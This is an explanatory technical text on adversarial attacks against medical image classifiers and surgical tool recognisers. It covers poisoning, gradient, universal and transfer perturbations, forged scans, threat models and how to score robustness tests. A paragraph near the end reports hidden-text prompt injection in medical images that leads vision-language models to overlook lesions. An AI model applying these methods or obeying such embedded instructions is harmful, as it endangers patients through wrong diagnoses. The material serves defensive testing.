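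Abtahi and colleagues report that 100 to 500 poisoned examples have been enough for an attack in published experiments, regardless of the training set's size. In Cholec80, 250 frames would be about four minutes of one operation. But to support the claim that size doesn't matter, they cite a study that they group elsewhere with work on language models, so the claim may not hold for a network that processes surgical frames. They also describe their attack scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents".

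### Who would gain

The strongest motive described in the medical literature is money. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011. Much of this fraud involves no forged images, as in upcoding, where a clinic bills for a more expensive service than it provided. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start asking for an algorithm's confirmation before paying, which would give a dishonest clinic a reason to attack the algorithm. They give the example of a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer might respond to such cases by running every skin image through a classifier, and a similar fraudster could then perturb borderline images, on which even specialists disagree.

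If the rules obliged an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier found diabetic retinopathy, the insurer could also perturb mildly positive images to avoid some payments. A drug company could similarly alter the scans used to measure whether tumours shrank during a trial. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion per cancer drug four years after approval, so a small bias in a trial could be worth a great deal.

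A fraudster would probably try something simpler than a perturbation first. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes how the fraud might develop. A clinic starts by submitting photographs of other patients' moles. The insurer then checks that each image belongs to the right patient, which is feasible because skin, retinal and X-ray images can be almost as individual as fingerprints. The clinic needs a perturbation only after that check is in place, because a perturbation changes the diagnosis but leaves the patient recognisable. A dermatologist might also find that holding the camera at a certain angle changes the classifier's answer. No signature would detect this, and it would be hard to prove that the angle was deliberate.

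Some of these people might have good intentions. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller and adds phrases to the record that make an insurer's algorithm approve the drug. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, compares adversarial examples to the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and argues that the recommended countermeasures may do more harm than good. A hospital that blocks every workaround will also block those that correct wrong answers, so it needs to give doctors another way to challenge those answers.

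### Images that deceive people as well

Mirsky and colleagues showed that an attacker can deceive the radiologist as well as the model. Their software cuts a small cube out of a chest CT scan and fills the gap using a generative network. A version trained on cancers adds tumours, and another trained on very small benign nodules removes them. Possible motives include insurance fraud and making a political candidate withdraw. A blackmailer could also alter a few scans and demand money to reveal which ones.

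Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that some were altered. On the 20 genuine scans, they made one mistake in 60 readings. Where the software had added cancer, they diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings. Where it had removed cancer, they missed it in 81 of 90 readings, or 90%, although the paper's summary gives 94%. A lung-screening model misdiagnosed all 30 scans with added cancer and 26 of the 30 with cancer removed, but the paper states elsewhere that the model misdiagnosed every altered patient.

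The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removed ones, though each percentage comes from only 15 readings. Cruder forgeries, made by a program that pasted a real tumour into a scan, worked less well. One radiologist who knew to look for fakes identified all ten, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

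In March 2026, *Radiology* published a study by Tordjman and colleagues of entirely artificial X-rays. According to SciTechDaily, 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries reviewed 264 X-rays. Half were real, and the rest came from ChatGPT or from RoentGen, a Stanford model that generates chest X-rays. Before they knew the purpose of the study, 41% of the radiologists, or seven of the 17, noticed that some images looked artificial (Blum, 2026, *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*). Because the sample was so small, the true figure for radiologists in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 67%.

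Once the radiologists knew that the set contained fakes, their average accuracy rose to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual radiologists identified between 58% and 92% of the ChatGPT images, and years of experience made no difference. An average accuracy of 75% would be of little use in daily work. If one X-ray in a thousand were fake, a radiologist who judged 75% of the fakes and 75% of the real images correctly would wrongly flag about 333 real X-rays as fake for every fake found.

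Fabricated images call for different defences from perturbations. If a forged X-ray shows a convincing fracture, a classifier that reports a fracture has labelled the image correctly, so making it more robust doesn't help. A radiologist who checks the result can catch a perturbation, because the label doesn't match the image, but can't be relied on to catch a forgery. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and generated X-rays.

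Comparing an image with the patient's earlier ones might catch a wholly generated X-ray, because its bones would not match the patient's. It would be less likely to catch the altered CT scans, which keep nearly all of the patient's own anatomy. Digital signatures added at capture would work against both, if the viewing software checks them. The *Radiology* team recommends these signatures along with invisible watermarks.

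### How realistic is any of this?

An intruder who already controls a hospital's systems can usually alter the report, which is far easier than designing a perturbation. But the dermatologist controls only the photograph and can't change the insurer's decision, and a hospital technician may handle images every day without permission to sign reports. Altering a report also leaves the original image in the archive, where a second radiologist could find the discrepancy.

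Attackers also need less knowledge and time than the objection implies. Finlayson and colleagues misled their classifiers with transfer attacks, although this was easier because the substitute networks had the same design as the targets. Mirsky and colleagues automated their tampering so that it could run inside a hospital network with no outside connection. Automation makes it practical to alter thousands of images, but an intruder would still need a reason to do that instead of locking the files and demanding a ransom, which is simpler.

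Reported attacks support the sceptics. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in US healthcare in 2025. AuntMinnie's *Cybersecurity* page lists breaches at radiology practices, including one that affected 348,118 patients of Northwest Radiologists and Mount Baker Imaging and another that affected more than 1.4 million at Radiology Associates of Richmond. These are reports of exposed data, with no mention of altered images. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, and no documented case against a clinical imaging system appears to have emerged by October 2026.

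At the 2026 meeting of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), the chair of its security committee, Po-Hao Chen, said that "no published data exists on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically", according to Healthcare in Europe. He said in the same sentence that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, so that claim must rest on something other than published data. His statement covers only hospital departments, so it doesn't contradict the reported breaches at independent practices.

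The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that perturbation attacks don't happen than it would be for ransomware, because ransomware victims always find out. A hospital that doesn't digitally sign its images has no routine way to discover that someone changed them by four grey levels. Still, a hospital with a limited budget should deal first with the attacks that are known to happen.

Chen was also the lead author of *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues), guidance that the American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM issued in 2025. Most of it concerns data breaches and ransomware. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* lists encryption, backups, regular updates, limits on which programs may run, and a team prepared to respond to an attack. According to Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from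 new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity guidance*, the guidance also treats AI and cloud storage as added risks and recommends monitoring for adversarial threats. Encryption and access limits would also make image tampering harder, so a hospital can adopt them without first settling the dispute about perturbations.

### A threat model for a tool recogniser

A first threat model for a system that identifies instruments in gallbladder surgery might include four attackers. These are hypothetical examples, since no source describes a real attack on such a system.

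| Attacker | Reach | Possible aim | Easier way to the same end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or clinic submitting a recorded operation | the whole video, with no time limit, but not the model | a better skill score, or payment for a step not performed | cutting or replacing footage |
| Intruder on the operating-room network | the live feed, perhaps only the recogniser's copy | a missed warning, or disruption | switching the feed off |
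| Person who labels training videos | some of the training frames and labels | a tool that the model misses under chosen conditions | none without more access |
| Supplier's engineer | the weights, the software and the input | sabotage or extortion | changing the software |

The surgeon or clinic is the most plausible attacker in the table, because they already have the video and don't need to break in. The appropriate test for this attacker is a transfer attack on recorded video, with a human reviewer checking that the altered video still looks genuine. Testing for the intruder would need to apply the 40-millisecond limit and establish where the video splits. The supplier's engineer can run white-box attacks but could also change the displayed labels directly, so controls on software updates matter more against this attacker than the network's robustness.

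These priorities depend on what the hospital does with the output. Nobody has much reason to attack a recogniser that only indexes an archive. If the hospital later uses the same labels to assess surgeons or justify bills, surgeons and clinics gain a motive, and the threat model needs rewriting even though the software hasn't changed.

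## Testing a still-image classifier with deliberate attacks

An attack test measures how many of a classifier's correct answers stay correct after the images are deliberately altered. Testers run the classifier on labeled images and record which ones it gets right. They then alter those images within a stated limit and count the correct answers again. The threat model determines what they may use to make the alterations. Testers use the classifier's own weights if the attacker is a supplier's engineer, but they have to build the attack on a substitute model if the attacker is a dermatologist with a camera, who has no access to the weights.

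The white-box test is worth running in either case, because weights can leak and a classifier that withstands an attacker who has them should also withstand the dermatologist. But a classifier that fails it may still be hard for her to fool, so the testers need to run the weaker attack too.

### Attacks that use the weights

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the whole change in one step:

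x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel value, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. With ε = 4/255, a pixel value of 120 becomes 124 if raising it increases the loss, and 116 if lowering it does.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the calculation in smaller steps of size α:

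x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = clip(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ⁱ⁾, y)))

The clip operation is the projection. It moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the limit. If α is 2 grey steps and ε is 4, the pixel that started at 120 moves to 122, then to 124, and stays there because 126 is beyond the limit. If the gradient changes sign, the pixel returns to 122, a correction that FGSM can't make. Testers often run PGD from several random starting points within the limit and count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

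The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. For a change η, it minimises

‖η‖² + c · g(x + η)

where ‖η‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes and g measures how far the correct class still leads the best wrong one. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a certain error. Since this attack has no fixed limit, it should eventually succeed on nearly every image, and the informative result is how large a change it needed.

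AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so testers can't weaken the test with badly chosen settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and the other using a rescaled loss that still gives a useful gradient when the classifier is very confident. The third, FAB, searches for a small change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It recolours randomly placed squares and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error.

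AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose a classifier labels 180 of 200 images correctly before any attack. If the three gradient attacks together cause errors on 80 of those and Square Attack causes errors on 70, with 60 in common, then AutoAttack causes errors on 90.

Medical classifiers are often incompatible with the standard AutoAttack package. Its rescaled loss uses the difference between the highest and third-highest outputs, so it needs at least three classes, and the version for targeting a chosen wrong class needs at least four. A classifier that decides between pneumonia and no pneumonia has only two. Many chest X-ray systems give each disease its own yes-or-no score, which the package doesn't support either. In both cases, testers have to replace parts of AutoAttack and should report exactly what they ran.

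### Universal and transfer attacks

In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) built a universal perturbation by starting with a blank pattern and picking a training image at random. They used FGSM to find a small change that pushed this image towards an error, then added that change to the pattern. They repeated this with other images while keeping the pattern within a size limit. Building the pattern requires the model's weights and a collection of images, but anyone who has the finished pattern can add it to a new image without them.

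In a transfer attack, the testers run FGSM or PGD on the substitute network, which requires nothing from the target, not even its answers.

| Attack | Needed from the target | Work for each new image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | weights | one gradient |
| PGD | weights | one gradient per step, often 20 to 100 steps |
| AutoAttack | weights, or only scores for Square Attack | up to thousands of runs of the network |
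| Universal perturbation | weights, once | one addition |
| Transfer attack | nothing | the same as FGSM or PGD, on the substitute |

### Choosing the perturbation budget

An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 levels for each colour value and discards anything finer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier therefore should not change its answer when every pixel change is smaller than one level. One level, or 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, is thus a natural attack size to test first. Much smaller changes are also impractical, because saving the file rounds each value to the nearest level and erases any change of less than half a level.

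The upper limit on the budget depends on what a person would notice, which varies with the type of image. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues tried six budgets on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph-node tissue. At 0.02, the change was subtle but visible on the X-rays and almost invisible on the other two. They chose 0.02 for the rest of their work.

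The ε of 0.02 is easy to misread because the software had rescaled the pixel values to run from −1 to 1. On that scale, it equals 2.55 grey steps out of 255, whereas on a scale from 0 to 1 it would equal 5.1. Readers can't convert ε to grey steps unless a report also gives the scale.

The researchers judged visibility themselves by looking at the original and altered images side by side. A clinician sees only the altered image, which makes a change harder to spot, but knows much better what a normal X-ray looks like. Bortsova and colleagues recommend a study in which medical experts judge the images without knowing which ones are altered. Few hospitals will run such a study for every classifier, but even a trial with two or three radiologists would be better than copying a perturbation budget from research on everyday photographs.

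CT scanners and many X-ray detectors record 12 to 16 bits per pixel, or 4,096 to 65,536 levels. One 8-bit step covers 16 levels of a 12-bit image and about 256 levels of a 16-bit one, so an attacker can make much finer changes than an 8-bit file allows. Testers must also choose which range of values ε is a fraction of. CT values are in Hounsfield units (HU), with water at 0 and air at −1,000, and a typical scan covers about 4,096 HU. No screen shows all of these clearly at once, so radiologists view a narrower range, called a window, suited to the tissue they are examining.

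| ε = 4/255 as a share of | Width | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| The full range | 4,096 HU | 64 HU |
| A typical lung window | 1,500 HU | 24 HU |
| A typical soft-tissue window | 400 HU | 6 HU |

The choice of attack budget can determine whether the test is meaningful. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) used scans of a plastic test object whose inserts differ from the background by only 45 or 55 HU. A budget of 64 HU would be enough to erase one of these inserts or draw one that isn't there, so a network that changed its answer would be right.

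For CT, testers should therefore set ε as a share of the window that clinicians use for the task, convert it to stored values, and save the altered scan in its original format. They should also check how the scan looks in narrower windows. Radiologists view the brain in a window of 80 HU, where a change of 6 HU is about 20 grey steps out of 255 and might well be visible.

### Scoring the result

If a classifier gets 180 of 200 images right before an attack and 90 right after it, the result can be reported as 45% accuracy under attack, a drop of 45 percentage points, or a 50% relative drop in accuracy.

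| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 180/200 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 90/200 | 45% |
| Attack success, as a share of images that were right before | 90/180 | 50% |
| Attack success, as a share of all images | 110/200 | 55% |

The 55% includes 20 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The gap between the two definitions is much larger for a poor classifier. If it classifies only 80 of 200 images correctly and an attack makes it get 8 of those wrong, attack success is 10% by the first definition and 64% by the second. Robust accuracy avoids this confusion as long as the report gives clean accuracy beside it.

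Hirano and colleagues use another measure, the fooling rate, which is the share of all images on which the answer changes, whether or not the original answer was right. If the attack in the example also changed 12 of the 20 wrong answers to different wrong answers, the fooling rate would be 102/200, or 51%.

Success rates for attacks meant to produce a particular label also need a baseline. About 65% of the skin images that Hirano and colleagues used were classified as ordinary moles without any perturbation. An attack meant to produce that label would therefore have a success rate of about 65% even if it had no effect.

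The choice of denominator may explain the main finding of a recent study of transfer attacks. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on seven networks, using four collections of medical images and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Four of the networks were convolutional and three were vision transformers, a newer type that compares patches of an image with one another. The team built altered images on each network and tested them on that network and the others of the same type, in 3,500 combinations.

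Attack success hardly depended on the budget. It stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for transfer between convolutional networks, although the largest budget was 16 times the smallest, and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transfer between transformers. Across all combinations, the correlation between attack success and how similar the altered image looked to the original was only −0.11. Curl and colleagues conclude that a test should report both the success rate and the size of the change, because they measure different things.

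That is good advice, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The team used networks trained on everyday photographs and did not train them further on the medical images. They counted every wrong answer after an attack as a success and did not report accuracy on the unaltered images. A network guessing at random among the nine tissue types in one collection would be wrong 89% of the time without any attack. Many answers may have been wrong before the attacks, which could explain the high, flat success rates.

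The study's most successful transfer attack combined the gradients of all the networks of one type and reached 92.3%, compared with about 81% for the others. As Curl and colleagues describe it, the combination appears to include the target's own gradients, in which case it isn't a black-box attack. A team copying this method should leave the target out.

### Errors that spoil a test

Bortsova and colleagues summarise general advice on attack tests and add that, as far as they knew, no published study of medical systems had stated a threat model. Several studies had not adjusted the strength of their attacks to the images. Readers can look for signs of the most common errors.

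| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Too few steps | accuracy keeps falling when the testers double the number of steps |
| Blocked gradients | PGD does worse than FGSM or a transfer attack, or accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget |
| A single ε | the report gives one figure instead of a curve |
| Treating a patient's images as independent | there are many more images than patients, but the margins of error are narrow |

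PGD needs enough steps, at the chosen step size, to reach the perturbation limit. Two steps of 1/255 can't reach a limit of 4/255, so PGD with those settings tests a smaller budget than the one reported. Bortsova and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.02, which is enough to reach the limit with many steps left to change direction.

A gradient-based attack such as FGSM can't work if something blocks the gradient. Suppose the classifier's raw output for pneumonia is 20. The sigmoid turns this into a score of 0.999999998, which common software rounds to exactly 1. If the software calculates the loss from the rounded score, both the loss and the gradient are zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, and the testers record a correct answer. Steps that round pixel values, such as JPEG compression, can also block the gradient. Testers can attack the raw output instead of the score,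 treat the pixel-rounding step as if it changed nothing when they calculate the gradient, or use an attack that doesn't need gradients, such as Square Attack.

The CT study by Balli and colleagues may contain an example. Their network rates how certain it is that a faint disc is present in the test object. FGSM changed the rating on up to about 75% of images. The Carlini–Wagner attack is normally stronger and has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, yet it succeeded on only 52.3%. Balli and colleagues connect the lower rate with the smaller changes this attack makes, but without a limit it should have kept going until it succeeded. The network produces one continuous score, which the team divided into four classes to suit the attack software. That conversion may have left the attack without a useful gradient.

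Testing at a single ε can hide how quickly a classifier fails as the attack budget grows. In experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, a PGD transfer attack on retinal photographs lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.72 at ε = 0.01, to 0.56 at 0.02, and to 0.37, which is worse than guessing, at 0.04.

An attack tends to succeed or fail on all of a patient's images together, so 200 images from 40 patients contain less information than 200 images from 200 patients. If testers treat the images in the scoring example as independent, the 95% margin of error around the robust accuracy of 45% is about 7 percentage points. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images per patient and r is the correlation between them. With five images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 images are equivalent to about 67 independent ones, and the margin grows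 to about 12 points. The 30,000 scans that Balli and colleagues used are an extreme case, since they show only ten inserts. The team did keep closely related scans together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

A badly designed test can also exaggerate a weakness. Li and Liu (2023), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in lung scans, and FGSM reduced its accuracy on scans without the disease from 80% to 0%. They reported results for only that class, and a network that always answered "COVID-19" would also score 0% there. The figure comes from about 40 images. The budgets they illustrate run from 0.1 to 0.3, which would be 26 to 77 grey steps if pixel values were scaled from 0 to 1. They considered the change invisible at 0.1 but did not test this with radiologists.

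### One pattern for a whole clinic

Hirano and colleagues tested universal perturbations on classifiers of skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each task, they trained seven network designs, starting from ImageNet weights. Average accuracy was 87.3% on skin photographs, 95.8% on retinal scans and 98.4% on X-rays. The table shows results for two of the designs, with a limit on how much the perturbation could change each pixel value.

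| | Skin photographs | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Limit, in grey steps out of 255 | about 9 | about 15 | about 10 |
| Fooling rate, Inception V3 | 90.0% | 73.9% | 79.8% |
| Fooling rate, VGG16 | 86.4% | 74.9% | 50.0% |
| Random pattern of the same size, Inception V3 | 11.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The comparison with random patterns shows that the effect did not come from the size of the change alone. But the size limits are more than twice the 4/255 that many tests use. Hirano and colleagues stated them as 4% or 6% of the average size of an image, which makes the difference hard to see. They describe the patterns as almost imperceptible but report no test with clinicians.

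The classifiers with lower fooling rates did not necessarily hold up better. With a pattern added, VGG16 classified most chest X-rays as normal. Half of the test X-rays were normal, so only half of its answers changed, but it missed nearly every case of pneumonia. The retinal test set had four equally common classes, so a classifier that gives the same answer for every image would change about 75% of its answers, which is close to the rate for all seven designs. Balanced accuracy would have made the collapse obvious, because it would be 25% for such a classifier.

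Some of these patterns are also of limited use to an attacker, because a clinic would soon become suspicious of software that found the same disease in every patient. A fraudster who altered only a few selected images wouldn't raise that suspicion.

Hirano and colleagues built their patterns from the same medical images that had trained the classifiers. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) showed that keeping those images private doesn't prevent the attack. The team built patterns from 100,000 everyday photographs and added them to the same three kinds of medical image. With Inception V3, patterns 4% of the average image size changed about 80% of answers on skin images and about 50% on chest X-rays. On retinal scans, patterns 8% of the average image size changed 40% to 60% of answers.

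This is probably because the classifiers had first learned from everyday photographs, and fine-tuning on medical images left much of that learning in place. When Minagi and colleagues trained the networks from random weights instead, the patterns became less effective but still worked to some extent. Training from random weights also lowered accuracy on the skin images from 87.7% to 79.2%.

This is still a white-box attack because the attacker needs the classifier's weights, but it requires no patient data. Someone who extracts the weights from a commercial product could be in that position. The patterns made from photographs were better at hiding pneumonia than at faking it. Patterns meant to produce a "pneumonia" label succeeded on 60% to 80% of X-rays, but half of the X-rays would have had that label without the attack.

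### What a substitute has to share with its target

Transfer attacks are the most realistic test of an attack by an outsider, but their results depend heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Bortsova and colleagues measured this by changing one thing at a time. They used 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue, and two network designs. The table shows the AUC at their chosen budget, averaged over FGSM and PGD. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.50.

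| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target pretrained on ImageNet**, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Substitute pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Substitute pretrained, different design | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Substitute from random weights, different design | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| **Target from random weights**, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
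| Substitute from random weights, same design and images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, half as many different images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

An AUC of 0.00 means that every diseased retina got a lower score than every healthy one. The attacker did not have the target's weights, but trained a substitute of the same design on the same photographs, starting from the same public ImageNet weights. When the substitute had a different design and started from random weights, the same kind of target kept an AUC of 0.86. A hospital that tried only one substitute could therefore conclude that its retinal classifier was defenceless or nearly safe, depending on which substitute it used.

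Pretraining seems to help the attacker because both networks retain something from the same earlier training. On the retinal photographs, the effect was still large between networks of different designs, which suggests that an identical starting point is not the only cause. The effect was also strongest where pretraining had improved the classifier most. On tissue, where pretraining did not improve the classifier, attacks transferred less well between pretrained networks of the same design than between those without pretraining.

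The attack was also less effective when the substitute and target were trained on images of different patients from the same collection. An attacker who has to use images from another hospital would probably do worse, though Bortsova and colleagues did not test this. Earlier studies of medical transfer attacks had trained the substitute and target on the same images, so their success rates probably overstate how well these attacks would work against a classifier trained on private data.

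Training on a small dataset did not protect the retinal network from attack. With pretraining, the network became a useful classifier after learning from only 3,906 photographs, but an attack made with a pretrained substitute of the same design lowered its AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. When the network started from random weights and learned from the same number of photographs, an attack lowered its AUC only from 0.61 to 0.60. That small drop is not evidence of protection, because the network was hardly better than guessing before the attack.

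As a control that other tests could copy, the team shuffled each perturbation's values to random positions in the image and tested the classifier again. This keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern. At the chosen budget, the shuffled version left the retinal AUC at 0.85. At three times that budget, shuffled FGSM changes lowered it to 0.73, so some of the damage from the real attack at that strength came from ordinary image corruption.

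On retinal photographs, the single-step FGSM transferred better than PGD. In a white-box test this result would suggest a fault, but in a transfer test it can be real, because PGD's many small steps may overfit the perturbation to the substitute model. This is a good reason to try both attacks.

Ma and colleagues concluded from white-box tests that medical classifiers are especially easy to attack. In the black-box experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, the changes to the images became visible before the attacks reached full strength. White-box results greatly understate the difficulty for an outsider who has to guess the model's design, starting weights and training images, unless the developer used the same public ones as everyone else.

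### Changes that a pixel budget does not cover

A limit on how much each pixel can change is a poor description of some alterations, such as the digital watermarks that hospitals may add to protect images. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, embedded hidden messages of 100 to 1,000 bits in X-rays, brain MRI and lung CT scans. On the CT scans, the watermarks reduced the accuracy of three networks by almost 50%. Even the weakest watermark reduced the accuracy of one of them, MobileNetV2, by 12.2%.

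These watermarks are closer to a corruption than an attack, because nobody used gradients to design them. However, Apostolidis and Papakostas tried many positions in the image and reported the most damaging one for each setting. A hospital that always puts its watermark in the same place would probably see a smaller effect. The *Radiology* team recommended invisible watermarks as one protection against forged X-rays, so a hospital that adopts them should retest its classifiers on watermarked images.

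Image generators can also produce alterations that spread across the whole picture without looking like noise. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used Stable Diffusion, which creates images by removing noise step by step under the guidance of a text prompt. Their attack works as follows:

1. The software compresses the X-ray and adds noise to it.
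2. Stable Diffusion removes the noise, guided by the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a placeholder with no fixed meaning.
3. The classifier reads the rebuilt X-ray. The attack uses the classifier's gradient to adjust how the software interprets the prompt, while the generator and the classifier stay the same.
4. Among the versions that fool the classifier, the attack selects the one closest to the original.

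The attacker needs the classifier's weights to calculate the gradient in the third step. The attack lowered a DenseNet's AUC from 0.79 to 0.39 in a task with one disease, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and from 0.83 to 0.49 in a task with many diseases. It reduced performance more than FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner on all three network designs tested, and its images looked more like the originals than theirs did.

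Those comparisons are less impressive than they seem. Pal and colleagues do not state the budgets for FGSM and PGD, and the FGSM images have obvious noise all over them. On one network, a ResNet, PGD lowered the AUC for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745 and did less damage than FGSM. A white-box attack with many steps should lower the AUC much further, so the standard attacks probably had poor settings. The study also has no control in which Stable Diffusion rebuilds the X-ray without trying to fool the classifier, so some of the drop may come from the rebuilding alone.

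A clinician then compared readings of the original and altered X-rays. The reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the single-disease task and 73.8% in the task with many diseases. An adversarial example is, by definition, an image that a person still reads correctly. The other images may not qualify, because the alteration may have changed the visible signs of disease. If it did, the classifier may have been right to change its answer, and counting those images as successful attacks overstates its weakness.

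The gap between the two percentages could arise even if the attack distorted both groups equally, because a clinician judging many diseases has more opportunities to change an answer. If the clinician judged 15 findings on each X-ray and repeated each judgement independently 98% of the time, all 15 would match on only 74% of X-rays. Clinicians also sometimes give different answers when they read the same image twice. To separate these effects, a study would need to mix unaltered X-rays into the second reading and report the results for each finding. Pal and colleagues appear to have used one clinician, and they recommend repeating the assessment with several radiologists.

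Vision-language models, which accept an image and answer questions about it in ordinary language, can also be attacked through text inside the image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann and colleagues (2025) hid written instructions in medical images to make such models give harmful answers, for example by overlooking a lesion. Some of the text was too small or faint for a person to notice easily. They ran 594 attacks on four general-purpose models from 2024, and all four were susceptible. These results are a reason to test newer models, which may respond differently.

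An attacker who uses written instructions only has to add text to the image, and doesn't need the model's weights, its gradients or a substitute model. A pixel budget is a poor measure of the danger, because the instructions can be in plain white text in the black border of an X-ray, leaving the anatomy untouched. Testers should vary the wording, size, contrast and position of the text, and compare the model's answers with those it gives for the same image with harmless text. A classifier that only chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses can't follow written instructions, so it doesn't need this test.

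## Testing surgical tool and action recognition with deliberate attacks

Few researchers have deliberately attacked systems that interpret surgical images. The published tests cover networks that identify the tool in a laparoscopic frame, models that recognise action triplets, and robots that carry out small surgical tasks. Most do not report robust accuracy for each tool at a stated attack budget, which is the figure a hospital would most want, so readers have to calculate what the results imply about it.

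### How much change it takes to alter a tool label

In *Generating adversarial images to monitor the training state of a CNN model*, Ding and Möller (2021) wanted a way to judge how well a tool classifier had been trained. They fine-tuned AlexNet on frames from Cholec80, much as Twinanda and colleagues had done for EndoNet. Their network assigns exactly one tool to each frame, whereas EndoNet scores each of the seven tools separately, so they kept only the 80,190 frames that show a single tool, a little under half of the dataset. They trained the network on 25,000 of these and kept the rest for testing. From the test frames, they selected ten correctly classified frames for each tool.

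They probed the network in two ways. One was to blend two frames that show different tools:

x* = (1 − T)x₁ + Tx₂

Ding and Möller blended pairs of frames, raising the second frame's share of the blend, T, from 0 to 1 in small steps. They recorded the value of T at which the network first classified the blend as the second frame's tool. Pairing each of the 70 frames with the 60 that show other tools gave 4,200 cases.

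If the network switched directly from one tool to the other, it would do so at the same mixed picture whichever frame came first, and the two thresholds for a pair would add up to 1. In a third of the cases, however, the network at some point along the path named a tool that was in neither frame. For one pair the thresholds added up to 1.10, so the network gave some other answer for about a tenth of the path.

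These erratic outputs are not evidence that the network is vulnerable to attack, because a half-and-half blend has no single correct label. It looks like a double exposure, and a person would see both tools in it. The training data also contained no such images, which rarely occur in surgical video outside edited recordings with cross-fades.

The other probe was a real attack, a version of FGSM that takes repeated steps towards a chosen wrong label. Each step changed every pixel value by one grey level in the direction that made the network more likely to predict the wrong tool, and the attack stopped when the network predicted that tool. Ding and Möller tried six wrong tools on each of 70 frames, and for each of the 420 cases they recorded the mean absolute change across the frame's 154,587 pixel values.

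Turning class 3 into class 6 required the largest change on average, and turning class 6 into class 4 required the smallest. If the classes are numbered in Cholec80's usual order, hook to irrigator was the hardest change and irrigator to scissors was the easiest. Each average comes from only ten frames, so the ranking could easily change with another ten. Blending produced a different ranking, which did not surprise Ding and Möller because the two methods exploit different effects.

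Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, this attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so its success rate means little. The useful result is how large a change each frame needed. From those sizes, readers could calculate robust accuracy at any budget. At ε = 4/255, for example, it would be the share of frames that needed a change of more than four grey levels.

The average change needed to fool the network is not enough to calculate how many frames an attacker could fool with a given budget. Suppose that, out of ten frames, nine each need a change of one level and the other needs 31. The average is four levels, the same as if all ten frames needed four. With a budget of three levels (3/255), an attacker would fool the network on nine frames in the first case and on none in the second.

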